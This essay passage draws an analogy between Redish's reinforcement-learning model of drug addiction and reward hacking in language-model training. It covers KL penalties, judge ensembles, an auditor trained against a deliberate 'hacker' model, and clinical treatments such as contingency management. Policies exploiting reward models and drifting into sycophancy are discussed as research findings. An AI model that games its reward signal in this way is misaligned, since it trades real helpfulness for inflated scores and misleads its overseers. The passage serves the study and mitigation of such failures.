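With D = 0.025 and β = 0.1, the log-odds of choosing the drug can rise by at most 0.25. A learner that started at even odds would end up choosing the drug 56% of the time, however many doses it took.

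If each round includes one dose and η is 0.1, the log-odds rise by ηD, or 0.0025, every round without a penalty. The penalty reduces that rise by ηβ times the total shift so far, so the shift slows and stops at 0.25. The last column of the table shows Redish's kind of agent, which chooses in proportion to the critic's values, with an alternative worth 1.

| Rounds | Critic's value for the drug | Drug chosen by actor, no penalty | Drug chosen by actor, with penalty | Drug chosen directly from values |
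|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.16 | 56% | 54% | 54% |
| 1,000 | 3.41 | 92% | 56% | 77% |
| 10,000 | 25.9 | Almost 100% | 56% | 96% |

The penalty protects the actor while the critic's value keeps growing, but only because the actor stores its own propensities, which the penalty can hold near their starting point. An agent that chooses directly from values has no such propensities, so its odds of choosing the drug grow for as long as the drug's value does. Making this agent choose by the exponential formula, with the values in place of A, would not help, because the gap between the values would still have no limit after being divided by β.

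Even for a separate actor, the cap depends on where the KL penalty is applied. PPO usually subtracts it from the reward, which is inside the "max" in Redish's formula. Once the critic's value was high enough, the "max" would keep δ at D regardless of the penalty. For the cap to hold, the penalty would have to be applied directly to the actor's update.

The cap also applies only to the action that delivers the drug. At an earlier junction, the error on the turn towards the lever is the lever's excess value, which is 2.41 after 1,000 doses. Dividing by β gives a possible shift of 24 in the log-odds, so the penalty would do little to stop the learner from going to the lever. A brain would need a record of its pre-drug behaviour to serve as π₀, and no known part of the striatum keeps one.

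Some training methods deliberately move the reference point. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes reference resets, which periodically replace π₀ with the latest policy. In its experiments, resets worked better than keeping the original reference and weakening the penalty on a schedule, even though both methods have the same optimum if each stage converges. But if the error is constant, each reset allows another shift of D/β. After 20 stages, the limit in the example would be 5 rather than 0.25, and the learner would choose the drug 99% of the time.

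### Asking several judges

An ensemble scores each response with several reward models and combines the scores. It works when the models make different mistakes, since a response that fools one of them probably won't fool the rest. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, analyse what happens when the mistakes overlap. If J judges have equally variable errors with an average correlation of ρ, averaging them reduces the error variance as much as averaging

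J / [1 + (J − 1)ρ]

independent judges would. In their audit of real reward models, four judges were worth about 1.5 independent ones. That corresponds to a correlation of about 0.56, at which even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only 1.8. The true figure may be somewhat better, because they measured the errors against another learned judge, whose own mistakes look like errors that all the others share.

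They also tested the ensemble on school-level mathematics problems, where it was less good at finding correct answers than it had been at reducing exaggerated scores. A small language model wrote 32 answers to each of 120 test questions, and the judges picked one. Using five judges instead of one raised the share of correct picks by 2.8 percentage points on average (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8). This gain is small given the room for improvement. At least one of the 32 answers was correct for about 37% of the questions, but the five-judge average picked a correct one for only 10%.

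A more cautious approach lowers the score when judges disagree. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that several such rules are special or approximate cases of one formula:

cautious score = −β ln(average of e^(−r/β))

where the average runs over the judges' scores r. If two judges give scores of 3 and 1 and β is 1, the cautious score is about 1.57, compared with an average of 2. As β grows, the formula approaches the average, and as β shrinks, it approaches the lowest score. But if both judges wrongly give a 3, the formula returns 3 at every value of β.

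Afrin and Shihab prove that this weakness is unavoidable when only the judges' scores are available. If every judge overrates a response by the same amount, their scores are the same as if the response really were that good. Detecting a shared error therefore requires outside evidence or further assumptions.

A drug surge that reaches every estimator is a shared error of this kind. Suppose a brain had ten critics, each learning from the same δ. Each dose would add ηD to all ten values, so after 1,000 doses every value would be 3.41, as would their average and minimum. If some critics learned half as fast, the values would differ, and the brain could use the lowest one. That value would rise more slowly, but still without limit.

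An ensemble could help only if some of its members learned without the corrupted signal. A planning system with its own record of the drug's consequences might be one such member. But Simon and Daw suggested that a planner may use the critic's values for everything beyond the next few steps, in which case it would share the critic's error.

### Repairing the judge

Fresh labels on the policy's own outputs correct the reward model where the policy is now exploiting it. In the four-round experiment by Wolf and colleagues, the best approach was to train each new reward model on the comparisons from every round so far. Using only the latest comparisons, or a sample of fixed size from all the rounds, gave lower gold rewards. Averaging the reward models from successive rounds did no better than using the newest one, although ensembles came closer to the best method when the reward models were larger.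 All of these methods avoided the collapse that followed a single round.

*How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) addresses the related question of how to use a limited number of accurate labels before optimization begins. Its answer depends on which responses the developers choose to label, because the reward model has to be accurate on the responses the policy will produce as it is optimized, not just on those it produces at the start.

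Beigi and colleagues deliberately look for exploits by training one language model, the hacker, to earn high scores from a fixed reward model. They train another network, the auditor, to recognize the hacker's exploits from the reward model's internal activity instead of its score. On a test set of high-scoring responses, the reward model's average score was 0.91 for genuine answers and 0.89 for exploits. The auditor put the probability that a response was genuine at 0.89 for the genuine answers and 0.21 for the exploits.

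During policy training, the method multiplies each score by the auditor's probability raised to a power, usually 2. Genuine answers kept about 80% of their reward, and exploits kept 5–7%. This brought sycophancy almost back to its original level with hardly any loss of helpfulness (see the table above). Retraining the reward model on the hacker's outputs helped less, which suggests that the auditor added something beyond better training data. Beigi and colleagues designed the auditor, so an independent comparison would be valuable. They acknowledge that it may miss failures that come from the human preferences themselves.

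Relabelling would do little for a critic with Redish's floor, because δ would stay at D even if the last dose were relabelled as worth −5. Without the floor, a lower reward would reduce the critic's value estimate as usual, and anything that changed how rewarding the drug was would be a real counterpart to relabelling.

### Paying for abstinence

Contingency management gives patients vouchers, money or prizes for meeting a goal, most often a drug-free urine test. It makes the alternative to the drug more attractive without changing the drug's value. *The path forward for substance use disorder treatment using contingency management* describes it as the best-supported treatment for misuse of stimulants such as cocaine. According to *What does a dollar mean to you?*, larger rewards improve abstinence, as Redish's model would predict.

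The evidence on lasting effects is mixed. *Targeting Addiction Treatment Engagement* cites a meta-analysis in which patients were more likely to be abstinent a year after contingency management than after other treatments, and a study that found lower mortality among stimulant users. *Feasibility and acceptability of strategies aiming to increase smoking cessation rates* describes a trial with 70 homeless smokers in which rewards lengthened abstinence at first, but the groups were similar six months later. For cannabis, *Effectiveness and safety of psychosocial interventions* found little to no evidence that adding rewards for abstinence to therapy helped. The odds ratio was 1.81, but the interval from 0.61 to 5.41 is consistent with both harm and a large benefit.

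Redish expected vouchers to work best early in the change from casual use to addiction. In the worked example, the alternative wins half of the choices when its value matches the drug's, which is about 1 after 36 doses, 3.41 after 1,000 and 25.9 after 10,000. The model also implies that the old preference should return when the vouchers stop, because they do not lower the drug's value. The smoking trial fits this prediction, but the one-year results do not, unless patients had by then found other rewards to replace the vouchers.

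A voucher should work better against an overoptimized reward model, because the model's error does not grow with repetition. Under a KL penalty with coefficient β, a bonus of b for the honest answer lowers the log-odds of the exploit by b/β, so a bonus of 0.025 would permanently cancel an error of 0.025. Similarly, a small fixed penalty for each button press restored the performance of Metoyer's agents. But a language model has a vast number of possible exploits, and the bonus would have to exceed the largest error the policy could find. Developers would also need a reliable test for honesty, as clinics have urine tests for drug use.

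### Taking the reward away

In extinction, the learner encounters the cue, or performs the action, without receiving the drug. The clinical version is cue exposure therapy, in which patients face things they associate with drug use but do not use the drug. *The efficacy of conventional and technology assisted cue exposure therapy* reviewed 44 controlled trials, mostly on alcohol and nicotine. Cue exposure did better than the comparison treatment in 41% of the studies that measured craving and 57% of those that measured consumption. Many of the successful studies combined it with cognitive behavioural therapy, so exposure may account for only part of the benefit.

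The corrected version of Redish's model predicts a much stronger effect. When no drug arrives, the floor does not apply, and each visit to the lever lowers the lever's value by 10%. A value of 3.41, which took 1,000 doses to build, would fall below 1 after 12 visits and below 0.1 after 34. Under the original formula, the value could never fall. Abstinence without visits would leave the value unchanged in either version, because the critic updates a state's value only when the agent visits that state.

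Real relapse fits neither version well. *Super and deepened-extinction in human predictive learning* notes that typically fewer than half of people are still abstinent three months after quitting. It suggests that renewal may limit cue exposure, because a response that has disappeared in one place can return in another. Redish acknowledged that standard temporal-difference models handle extinction poorly, and suggested that a fuller model might let the learner create new states. A patient could then learn that a syringe in the clinic leads to nothing, while still valuing a syringe at home as highly as before.

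In language-model training, the counterpart is to stop rewarding an exploit and continue training the same policy. In the experiment by Wolf and colleagues, the obstacle to recovery was the policy's lack of variety rather than anything like renewal. Moving the policy's weights partway back towards their earlier values steadily improved results on average, but the worst runs did not recover.

People have no equivalent of resetting a policy to its original weights. The closest result in animals comes from Pascoli, Lüscher and colleagues, who reduced compulsive lever pressing in mice by weakening specific neural connections.

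### Blocking the signal

A medication could make the surge smaller or slower. In Redish's model, a smaller surge would only delay the problem. If a medication cut D by 90%, the critic's value would still rise with every dose but would take about ten times as many doses to reach the same excess. In Dayan's version, which has no floor, the actor's bias towards the drug settles at D, so the same medication would permanently reduce the bias by 90%. The two models therefore differ on whether partial blocking can be a lasting treatment.

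Cocaine would be the obvious drug for testing this, but the United States has no approved medication for stimulant use disorder. Naltrexone and disulfiram are approved for alcohol use disorder, but the role of D can't be isolated from their effects because both also change how rewarding a drink is. Suppressing the dopamine surge also may not remove a drug's appeal. Researchers who gave intravenous heroin to people on methadone saw strong euphoria without a rise in striatal dopamine.

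Blunting every reward in a language model would have the same effect as strengthening the KL penalty. The optimal policy depends on r/β, so halving all the scores is equivalent to doubling β, and the policy would lose good changes along with bad ones. A medication that blocks only one class of reward is more like the auditor, which lowers the scores of suspected exploits and leaves most others unchanged. Unlike a patient, who can stop taking naltrexone, a policy in training does not control whether the auditor stays on.
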